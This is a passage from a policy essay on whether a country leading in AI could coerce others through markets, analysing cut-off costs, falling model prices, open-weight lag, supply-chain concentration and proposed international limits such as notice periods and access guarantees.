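| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

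The equation predicts infinite output for A two months later, so it can describe only part of any real growth path. Forethought calls its argument speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

The calculation also assumes that A and B do not trade. A country with 25 percent of world output, roughly the American share, would fall behind a bloc of everyone else. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Forethought points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. Britain is a weak precedent because it started from a tiny share and never came near half. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

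Forethought takes most seriously the objection that countries behind the leader can copy what it invents. Workers in a German factory might, for example, use American AI to learn how to build better robots. The robots would then be in Germany, and if several American AI companies were competing for the business, the German firm might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales to friendly countries for years.

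In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argues that secrets would leak much less once AI systems did the research, because no human would know them. On this view, even a small country with a sufficient head start could outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The argument is persuasive about leaks through spying, but less so about leaks through products, which foreign buyers can take apart, and AI services, whose answers they can use to train their own models.

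Forethought's growth argument therefore counts against its claim about norms. Export controls may not break any general norm, but everyone could see if a government used them to hold back its friends. American partners and the chip industry objected to the Biden administration's worldwide limits on chip sales without needing a taboo against them.

However, a country can apply pressure long before it outgrows others. The United Arab Emirates wanted American chips for a data centre campus planned to use five gigawatts of power. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return. The Emirates judged the bargain worthwhile, and no rule forbade the United States from proposing it. This case is better evidence than any growth model that a country can apply pressure through markets alone.

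### What a cut-off would cost

How much a leader can demand depends on what its customers would lose by refusing. Suppose a country loses access to the leader's AI, and the best substitute costs three times as much for the same work. Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption used earlier for other supplies, total costs rise by a factor of 3^s, where s is AI's share of costs. The table also shows a better and a worse substitute.

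| AI's share of total costs | Substitute costs 1.5 times as much | 3 times as much | 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| 40% | 18% | 55% | 151% |

These increases in total costs are only illustrative. When AI is 1 percent of costs, even a terrible substitute is only a nuisance. At 10 percent, paying three times as much for AI would put many exporters out of business if their foreign competitors kept the leader's AI, because a 12 percent rise in costs exceeds many firms' profit margins. At 40 percent, a government would accept very burdensome demands to avoid being cut off.

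The table assumes that buyers respond to a higher price by using less AI and more of something else, such as staff. A company that has dismissed the staff cannot do this quickly. If it must keep using as much AI as before, tripling the price raises its total costs by 2, 20 or 80 percent at the three shares.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a reason to expect the share to grow. It argues that AI agents will turn capital into labour, so that a nation's power may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has. Wages make up more than half of national income in most rich countries, so a share of 40 percent would be possible if AI took over a large part of paid work.

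AI might also do a great deal of work but stay cheap, and so remain a small share of costs. That share would then be a poor guide to how much damage a cut-off would do, as it is for the magnets in a car.

### Falling prices

A threefold price difference matters less if prices are falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that scoring 75 percent on a test of doctoral-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for a few hundredths of a cent.

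At that rate, prices fall by two-thirds in about five months. A customer who had to switch to a substitute at three times the price would pay roughly what the leader charged for the same work five months earlier.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) is less reassuring. It analyzes 21,024 posted prices and finds that, adjusted for quality, they fell by about half each year, so a threefold difference would correspond to 18 months. It also finds that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because newer models work through problems at length and use more tokens, the fragments of text by which companies charge. These findings are compatible with Roodman's, because Roodman tracked the cheapest way to do a fixed task, whereas many customers have moved to models that think longer and cost more to run. A country would recover quickly from a cut-off if it could manage with last year's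 quality, but might not if it needed the newest models.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that the leading companies' prices fall too, so cheap open models threaten them less than it seems. Falling prices would soon make up for a hospital's loss of access to the leader's AI, because a hospital cares mainly about the absolute price. But an exporter whose competitors still use the leader's AI would stay at a disadvantage however cheap the substitute became.

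For ordinary work in late 2026, the substitute need not cost more. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model, launched in October by the Chinese company Moonshot, cost half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on an independent index that Claude led with 58. A model that costs less per token can still cost more per task, but a threefold premium looks too high for most uses today. It could be about right, or even too low, for tasks that only the best models can do.

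### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

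Other measurements give longer lags. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and by six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks in October. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

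The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public tests probably understate the lag. As Raschka acknowledges, the measurements also leave out models that companies use internally and have not released, so the best laboratories' true lead is longer by an unknown amount.

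Even so, years of heavy spending have not put closed developers years ahead of open ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that Llama 2, the main open model of 2023, scored about half as well as its closed rival GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of tests. By December 2024, an open Chinese model had roughly matched GPT-4o. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that an AI lead gives a country great power through markets alone, because a customer who can switch to an open model a few months behind the best closed ones does not have to accept harsh terms.

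A lag of a few months would matter much more if AI progress sped up. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems do AI research by themselves, and suggest that even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of development into a year. A three-month lag would then equal a lag of two and a half years at the present pace.

The lag already matters for defence against cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 test in which British and American government institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten. A country cut off from American models could face attackers with dangerous tools while its defenders lacked the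 best ones. Attackers are more willing than defenders to use stolen access, and export controls do little to stop them.

The open alternative also depends on hardware and politics. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for advanced AI. Marciniak argues that open models and falling prices lower the barriers to entry but don't end dependence on advanced chips and large cloud companies. A country that lost access to both models and chips could run its stored copies only on the machines it already had.

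Both governments may restrict open models too. In July, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back* that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, and Washington towards barring American agencies and companies from using Chinese ones. Moonshot's November release shows that China had not yet ended open releases. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough computing power to run them, since a download site can disappear as suddenly as an online service.

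### What the leader still needs from others

The leading countries are also customers. Akimitsu compared the layers of AI supply using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Albert Hirschman introduced the index in 1945, the year he published his book on trade and power. A single supplier gives 100² = 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

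| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 1,150 | 8.7 | United States and China |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | South Korea and United States |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | Taiwan |
| Rare earth processing | 8,100 | 1.2 | China |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 | 1.0 | China |
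| Most advanced lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 | Netherlands |

American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The market for AI models scores well below that, so a state that leads only in models controls the layer that customers can most easily replace. But the score is based on current use, and would understate concentration if only the best model could do some vital task. The physical layers are the most concentrated, and the United States hosts few of them.

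American export rules already reach the Taiwanese and Dutch companies, so Chinese minerals are the main input that Washington can't control. Research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief* found that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. If China led in AI, dependence on foreign suppliers would therefore restrain it more than it would restrain the United States in the same position, at least until China could make its own advanced chips.

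These restraints could disappear. Akimitsu found that mineral deposits are less concentrated than the refineries that process them, so other countries could reduce the concentration by building their own refineries. Hendrycks and colleagues urge the United States to manufacture advanced AI chips at home, because a crisis over Taiwan could cut off its supply. This is a sensible precaution, but if it succeeded, the United States would also have less to lose by coercing the countries that supply it now.

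Forethought thinks a leader might accept a large temporary loss to become independent. Suppose trade stopped suddenly and output fell by two thirds everywhere. A country that had produced 60 percent of the world's output would still produce 60 percent. If its economy were doubling every year, it would regain its old level in about 19 months. At the 2 or 3 percent growth usual in rich countries today, recovery would take around four or five decades, so no government would consider it. The claim that self-interest will stop restraining the leader therefore depends heavily on very fast growth.

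Foreign customers are a weaker restraint than foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and depend on investors' confidence, so losing foreign customers would hurt them. But the government decides whether to cut those customers off, and it is the companies that bear the loss. Anthropic's commercial interest in serving foreigners did not prevent the June shutdown.

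### Would others know when to resist?

Countries can protect themselves without agreeing on a signal. Unlike a bank that leaves SWIFT, a ministry that switches to an open-weight model does not need others to switch with it. The response to the June cut-off could be fast because each customer could decide on its own whether to keep a second supplier.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open or licensed models for government and essential services would cost a country tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The country could also build an approximate copy of last year's best model, since improved methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) likewise concludes that restricting access works only in the short term and may push countries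 towards Chinese AI.

Protection takes much longer and costs much more when it requires one of the newest models. The cost of training such a model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will probably pass a billion dollars by 2027. The European Union plans centres with about 100,000 chips each, whereas SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee already has some 550,000. Many national projects also still depend on the country they are meant to protect against. In a survey that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about 70 percent of the projects have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American.

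Few countries can compete in advanced AI computing alone. Britain, for instance, increased its public AI computing power about tenfold in roughly a year, but its largest machine still uses only about 5 megawatts, and a single leading training cluster uses some 25 to 35 times as much. These countries therefore need to act together, which is harder without a recognised line between acceptable and unacceptable coercion, because each new licence condition may look too small to justify a costly joint response.

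Hendrycks and colleagues expect the strongest rivals to resist even without a norm. They argue that a superpower would sabotage another's AI project rather than accept a large disadvantage, and that fear of sabotage already deters any bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. For deterrence to work, each side has to know what would provoke an attack, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to distinguish "destabilizing" projects from ordinary commercial services.

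An AI lead that grows through markets could stay on the permitted side of that distinction. The same data centre can serve paying customers and train the next model, and a government that bombed it because of its owner's market share would look like the aggressor. The threat of such strikes might deter a sudden bid for military supremacy, but it would do less to stop other countries from slowly becoming dependent on the leading state. It would also do little for a country such as Kenya, which could not credibly threaten an American data centre.

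Allies of the leader also have reason to be cautious, because they could be excluded later. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought doubts that this fear would prevent a bloc from forming, because a shared ideology could hold it together and a single country does not have to worry about splitting. But the June 2026 cut-off hit allies as well as rivals, which should make the fear more vivid.

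### The case for keeping economic pressure

A norm strong enough to stop an AI leader from using economic pressure could also stop others from using it against a dangerous leader. The LessWrong commenter who thought a small country could outgrow the world named only a trade embargo and a physical attack as ways to prevent it.

If a taboo ruled out economic measures, states might be left with the responses that Hendrycks and colleagues list: spying, then covert sabotage of a rival's training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Withholding chips, machines or minerals is slower than any of these, but a government can reverse it, and it does not require attacking another country's territory.

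Agreements to slow AI development could need economic pressure too. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could verify that rivals had stopped. They conclude that states will break such treaties unless threatened with force. Economic penalties are a middle course between trusting a rival's promise and bombing its data centres. Countries that supply the leading state, such as the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and China, are best placed to impose them.

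The same reasoning applies to aggression. If a country with powerful AI invaded a neighbour, other countries would want to stop selling it chips and minerals. If the invader lacked such AI, the country leading in AI could refuse to let the invader use its models. A taboo that forbade all such restrictions equally would protect the invader.

But economic pressure can provoke the violence it is meant to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that fear of a rival's rapid rise may tempt a state to strike before it is too late. A country that loses access to advanced chips has reason to expect to fall behind, so denying it chips could make sabotage more likely. Chip denial also works imperfectly. Trade data cited by Stewart suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

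Governments would also decide for themselves which projects were dangerous, and they would have a stake in the decision. The Stimson Center notes that officials can use measures against AI risk to discipline uncooperative companies. They could use the same measures against trade rivals, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason, as they did when Washington shut off Anthropic's models.

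On balance, these objections are reasons to use economic pressure over AI carefully, not to rule it out. The case for keeping that option is strongest when the target can end the pressure by accepting inspections or stopping a particular kind of training. It does not support cutting off a country's hospitals to win a better trade deal, because that would neither slow a dangerous project nor respond to aggression.

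### What would make the worry stronger or weaker

By withholding AI models, a leading state in December 2026 could seriously harm particular users, especially those who defend computer networks, but it probably could not dictate terms to a large economy. Cutting off chips would be more serious because chips, unlike some models, cannot be downloaded.

The worry would become much stronger if AI grew to a large share of costs while the best substitute fell further behind. Either change alone would matter less. If AI made up 40 percent of costs, a substitute that cost 50 percent more would raise total costs by 18 percent, which is painful but comparable to shocks that countries have survived. Refusal becomes nearly impossible only when the substitute is poor. That could happen if automated AI research turned a lag of months into the equivalent of years, or if China and the United States decided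 to stop the release of strong open-weight models.

Whether the leading country is restrained also depends on who controls AI within it. Several companies competing for foreign customers will keep prices low and spread the technology, whatever their government prefers. If one company had the only advanced models, or if officials approved every important customer, the government could use access as a bargaining tool much more precisely than it did in June 2026.

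The worry would be weaker if two or more rival countries stayed close to the frontier, since each would want the customers the other had alienated. This competition would not help a country that both rivals wanted to punish. It would also fail if each rival demanded that its customers avoid the other, as the United States did with the Emirates.

Much also depends on whether AI becomes essential before the leading state secures its own supplies. If it does, other countries will have leverage, because the leader will still need Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Chinese minerals. If the leader secures its supplies first, they will have to rely on whatever rules and alternatives they established earlier.

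## Which limits on economic coercion could hold?

Countries that depend on a dominant state gain most from limits agreed before a crisis. A limit can be useful without the force of a taboo, but it has to survive the moment when a powerful government would like to ignore it. The record of earlier rules suggests four tests:

- Can others see a breach? Anyone could recognise a general UN embargo, but when China closed its border with Mongolia it could blame the trains.
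- Is the baseline agreed? Nicaragua won its case over the American embargo only because a treaty had settled what trade it could expect.
- Do the strongest states gain from keeping the limit? The Security Council gave up general embargoes once its members had targeted sanctions to use instead.
- Who answers a breach? The WTO ruling against American steel tariffs never became binding, because Washington had disabled the appeals body.

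A proposed limit that fails one test may still do some good, but if it fails the first two, nobody can tell when a government has broken it.

### Wide agreement before the worst sanctions

In *Economic Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Diplomatic Courier, March 2022), Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, supported the sanctions on Russia but called for "economic arms control". He wanted more destructive measures to require more agreement from other countries. Governments could freeze the assets of an aggressor's elite with little support, but they would need the widest consensus to attack the aggressor's currency or financial system.

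Rajan feared that governments would otherwise protect themselves in wasteful ways. They might limit their companies' foreign borrowing to need fewer reserves, or invite foreign banks in so they could later hold the banks' assets hostage.

Sanctions work better when more countries join, so governments already have some reason to seek agreement. But a state that can threaten secondary sanctions can force others to take part, which is why Rajan specified that the consensus must be voluntary. The American campaign against Iran in 2018, which European governments opposed, would have failed this requirement.

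The freeze of Russia's reserves is harder to judge. The governments that issue nearly all the world's reserve currencies supported it, but China and India did not. Whether there was a consensus depends on whose consent counts, and Rajan did not settle that. If the group includes an aggressor's friends, they can block action much as Russia can in the Security Council. Requiring a two-thirds majority instead would avoid a veto, but rich countries are very unlikely to let others vote on how they use their own currencies.

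Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, supported Rajan's call in The Japan Times but pointed out that nobody has a clear list of economic weapons or credible estimates of the damage each one does. Without these, governments cannot rank measures by destructiveness. Basu also urged the United States to make more use of secondary sanctions against buyers of Russian oil, which Rajan's rule would exclude. This suggests that even people who want rules find it hard to give up a weapon during a war they think just.

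A ban on forging another country's currency could hold, though it would change little because powerful states rarely want to use this weapon. Basu gives the example of a powerful state that starts hyperinflation in a poor country by printing the poor country's currency and scattering the notes over its cities. Forged notes are physical evidence, no government claims a right to print another's money, and the United States has more to lose from forgery than any other country. A 1929 convention already requires its members to punish people who counterfeit foreign currency.

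### A convention to protect civilians

Millar and Tilahun propose a treaty that would bind states acting alone as well as the UN. It would have six principles:

1. Exemptions for humanitarian goods and basic needs would be automatic, and would cover housing, education and sanitation as well as food and medicine.
2. Governments would have to distinguish decision-makers from civilians and spare the sectors and infrastructure that civilians need to survive.
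3. Governments could not take measures that foreseeably destroy a country's basic economic integrity, for example by collapsing its currency, disabling its utilities or cutting off its foreign trade.
4. Infrastructure critical to the world economy, such as payment systems, civil aviation, internet cables and shipping lanes, would be politically neutral.
5. Governments would have to assess the humanitarian effects of serious measures before imposing them and at regular intervals afterwards, and to include overcompliance in the assessment.
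6. Independent experts would hear complaints and recommend changes, and an international body would monitor compliance, as one does for the ban on chemical weapons.

The third principle would fill a gap in today's humanitarian exemptions, because an exemption for medicine does little for a hospital that has no electricity. But the word "foreseeably" is hard to apply, because a measure could be judged by what officials expected or by what happened. On 1 March 2022 Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, said that the West would cause the collapse of the Russian economy, yet the rouble had recovered by April. The freeze therefore broke the principle only if officials' expectations count rather than results. Russia prevented the collapse partly by its own efforts, so a test based on results would give less protection to a government that managed its economy well.

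A sanctioning state can also blame the target's own policies for the damage. Millar and Tilahun's advice to American officials suggests a way around this problem. The Treasury would monitor inflation, exchange rates, imports of essential goods and the condition of clinics and waterworks, and set thresholds that trigger a review. If a country's insulin imports fell by 40 percent in the three months after sanctions on its banks, the sanctioning government would have to license more payments or explain publicly why it would not, without anyone having to prove the cause. This is weaker than a prohibition, but it can work while the two sides disagree about blame. The figures would have to come from sources the target does not control, given what happened with the 1999 survey in Iraq.

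The fourth principle passes the first test easily, since everyone notices when a country's banks lose access to SWIFT. It also has a precedent in the Suez Canal, which an 1888 convention declared open to ships of every flag in war and peace. Egypt kept Israeli ships out for about thirty years, even though the Security Council called on it to stop in 1951. The breach was visible and the baseline was written down, but no state was willing to enforce the rule.

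A neutral payment system would also have to serve the banks that finance an invasion. Other governments could still freeze the aggressor's assets and refuse to sell it technology, and countries would have less reason to build rival payment systems. But the United States would give up its strongest economic weapon for that last benefit, which the evidence since 2022 suggests it does not yet badly need.

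Neutrality is more realistic for functions that keep people safe, such as repairing undersea cables and supplying parts for airliners. States that impose sanctions also benefit from this neutrality, because their own citizens use the same cables and fly on the same routes. The International Court of Justice's 2018 order on Iran already protected parts for civil aircraft. Aviation complaints can also go to the International Civil Aviation Organization. Qatar complained to it after neighbouring states closed their airspace, and in 2020 the court confirmed that the organisation could consider the case.

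Millar and Tilahun concede that a treaty is "highly unlikely in the near term". They would start with a voluntary code among like-minded states, have regional organisations test ways to monitor it, and move to a treaty later. They reply to sceptics that states accepted rules protecting medical care and aid in war, and that a government refusing similar limits on sanctions would damage its reputation. The argument about reputation is doubtful for the United States, which publicises its sanctions. A code could still matter if the European Union joined, because the EU imposes many sanctions and has already added humanitarian exemptions to its own programmes.

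One of their suggestions, which needs no treaty, is for the US Treasury and the American bank regulators to jointly guarantee that banks will not be punished for handling licensed humanitarian payments. Banks ignored John Kerry's assurances about Iran in 2016, but a written guarantee from the agencies that impose the penalties should reassure them more than a speech by a secretary of state. Some banks would still refuse small payments because the guarantee would not make them profitable.

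### A doctrine for the United States

A state might also limit itself for its own benefit. Farrell and Newman compare economic weapons with nuclear ones, which suggests why a doctrine would help, since a government whose rivals have the same weapons needs to think about escalation in advance. CNAS's *Why the United States Needs Economic Coercion Doctrine* (2026), by the air force officer Mary Hossier, proposes that officials state before acting what their political objective is, how the pressure is supposed to achieve it, and when they would escalate or grant relief. Hossier's example of failure is the sanctions on Russia after 2014, which continued without clear conditions for tightening or ending them while Russia adapted.

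*Hit It with Your Best Shot* develops the idea from 20 cases of American pressure. It adds a "theory of failure", which defines in advance the signs that a campaign is not working, and a "theory of restraint", which sets out what the United States will rule out for strategic, practical or moral reasons. It also recommends mandatory annual reviews and warns against pressure that causes serious civilian harm.

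A doctrine does best on the third test, because the United States would write it to serve its own interests, which seem to favour some restraint. CSIS's *The Limits of Coercion* argues that American tariff threats have led countries from Canada to South Korea to diversify their trade, and that Chinese pressure on Japan backfired when voters gave Prime Minister Takaichi's party a parliamentary majority.

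Hossier writes that doctrine informs judgement without constraining it, so a president who ignored it would break no rule. The Treasury's 2021 review gave similar advice, with little result. A doctrine is also meant to make coercion work better, which could lead to more of it. Its supporters can reply that clear conditions for relief also help the target. If Congress required published annual reviews, outsiders could at least see when a campaign had met its own definition of failure but was continuing anyway.

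### Guarantees of access to AI

Customers had no contractual remedy when the American order of June 2026 shut off Anthropic's newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent countries to negotiate standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies. Under these assurances, the United States would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt them where possible and offer remedies if access failed.

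American practice in autumn 2026 was far from this. *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, in The Information, described companies' uncertainty over a "trusted partner" programme that gives early access to the most advanced models. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had not published its framework for such models, and that it was unclear whether the framework stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The same week, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision. Because the framework was unpublished, Britain could complain that the block was unfriendly but could not show that it broke Washington's own criteria.

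Developers might use published criteria to evade restrictions, as Nvidia did when it designed chips to fall just outside the export rules. To limit this, the government could publish the kinds of danger that justify a restriction and the procedure for imposing one, but keep the details of its tests secret.

**Notice.** The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that customers seek notice and transition periods in their contracts. Suppose a hospital group needs 20 days to move to another model and loses €1 million for each day without one. It would lose about €20 million with 90 minutes' notice, €6 million with two weeks' and nothing with a month's. Notice does not help if the substitute is much worse, so it protects users who are sensitive to a cut-off more than those who are vulnerable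 to one.

A government that has just learned of a dangerous fault in a model cannot wait a month to restrict it, because attackers would use the time. But the fault is dangerous whoever exploits it, so the rule could allow immediate orders that restrict a model for everyone and require notice for orders that single out foreigners. Others could easily check which kind of order a government had issued. The government would also bear some of the burden of an emergency order, because its own citizens would lose access too. Officials would probably still want an exception for agencies repairing the fault.

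Woodward and Rogoyski propose that national cybersecurity agencies, operators of essential services and incident responders in allied countries keep their access to AI models even when others lose it. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reported that the organisations testing their systems with Mythos before the June order included some in health care, communications, power and water. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied experts asked the government to lift it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

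A rule protecting "cyber defence" would be hard to apply, because a defender and an attacker may ask a model to find the same flaw. Protecting named organisations is easier. The American government showed this was practical in June, when it exempted more than 100 American companies and institutions. Protecting hospitals is simpler still, because most of what they need does not require a model that can write attacks.

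A list can also become a means of coercion. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that selective access lets a government reward countries for aligning with it. At the G7 summit in June, diplomats told Reuters that "trusted partners" could be countries or companies. A list of organisations chosen by published criteria would be harder to abuse in this way than a list of friendly countries.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* observes that American control is strongest while an American company hosts the model. Moving the data centre abroad does not change this if the same company still runs it. In June, customers who used Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to the model's supplier. A country needs stored weights, machines to run them, and people who regularly practise switching over.

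Developers of closed models have good reason not to hand over the weights of their best systems, because a thief could copy them. They might instead license an older model to a foreign government. It would be adequate for most hospital work but not for defence against attackers with newer tools, so allies would still depend on promises of access to the newest models.

### When a security order overrides a contract

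To solve this problem, a promise has to bind the government. A promise from the developer is not enough, because the developer will obey if the government orders it to stop, and most contracts excuse it for doing so. Even a treaty may not bind the government for long, since the United States withdrew from treaties with both Nicaragua and Iran.

American farm exports suggest a better model. In January 1980 President Carter stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union over its invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviet Union bought grain elsewhere, and American farmers were furious. In the Futures Trading Act of 1982, Congress protected farm exports already under contract for delivery within 270 days of an embargo. A similar law could guarantee existing foreign customers of AI models a period of notice. American companies that lost business could sue to enforce it, much as one of Anthropic's customers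 sued over the June order, so the protection would not depend on a foreign government's ability to retaliate.

The 1982 act has an exception for war and declared national emergencies, and presidents declare emergencies often. An AI law would probably have the same exception. Congress could narrow it by making an emergency order expire after, say, 14 days unless the government gave a court its reasons. Judges usually defer to the executive on security, but a deadline would still prevent an unexplained order from lasting indefinitely. AI companies would have to lobby for such a law, as farmers did, but they may prefer to stay on good terms with the officials who approve their models.

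A promise is also more credible if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries link AI access to what they supply, such as Dutch lithography machines, and seek enforceable guarantees when they buy American chips, cloud services and models as a package. This helps the Netherlands much more than countries without such assets, such as Kenya, unless those countries negotiate as part of a larger group.

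Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from Europe's decision to build Galileo that assurances are "never fully credible", even between allies. The American government seems similarly cautious about its own suppliers. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed US national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems. Allies that want the same can't reasonably be accused of disloyalty.

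### Narrow limits and a general ban

The table applies the four tests to the main proposals and to a general ban.

| Limit | Can others see a breach? | Is the baseline agreed? | Do the strongest states gain? | Who answers a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ban on economic coercion | Often not | No | No | Victims, by means the ban forbids |
| Wide consent for attacks on a currency | Partly | No | Little | Nobody in particular |
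| No measures that foreseeably wreck an economy | Only in hindsight | Partly | Little | A new international body |
| Neutral payment systems | Yes | Partly | No | A new international body |
| Safe repair of cables and aircraft | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Courts and the aviation organisation |
| Guarantee for banks handling humanitarian payments | Yes | Yes | Yes, at little cost | The banks' regulators and courts |
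| Notice before cutting off foreign AI users | Yes | Yes, once a law sets the period | Yes, by keeping customers | Courts in the supplying country |
| Continued AI access for listed hospitals and defenders | Yes, if the list is public | Mostly | Yes, against shared attackers | Allies, by protest, unless a law lets courts act |

The limits in the last four rows are the most likely to hold because they restrict how a state coerces others without stopping it from doing so. Washington, for example, could still cut off a country's access to American models after giving notice. These limits would spare hospitals and airline passengers some of the harm, but they would do little for a government facing demands that would be too damaging to refuse.

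A general ban would address that problem, but unlike narrower limits, it would need an exception for retaliation. Short of force, the main way to punish a state for economic coercion is to impose economic losses on it, as the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument allows. Many states kept a similar right to retaliate when they joined the 1925 ban on using gas in war, and that ban survived because it was usually possible to tell who had used gas first. In a trade war, though, each side can point to something the other did earlier. If China had called its magnet controls retaliation, it could have cited American tariffs, and Washington could have cited decades of Chinese trade practices in reply.
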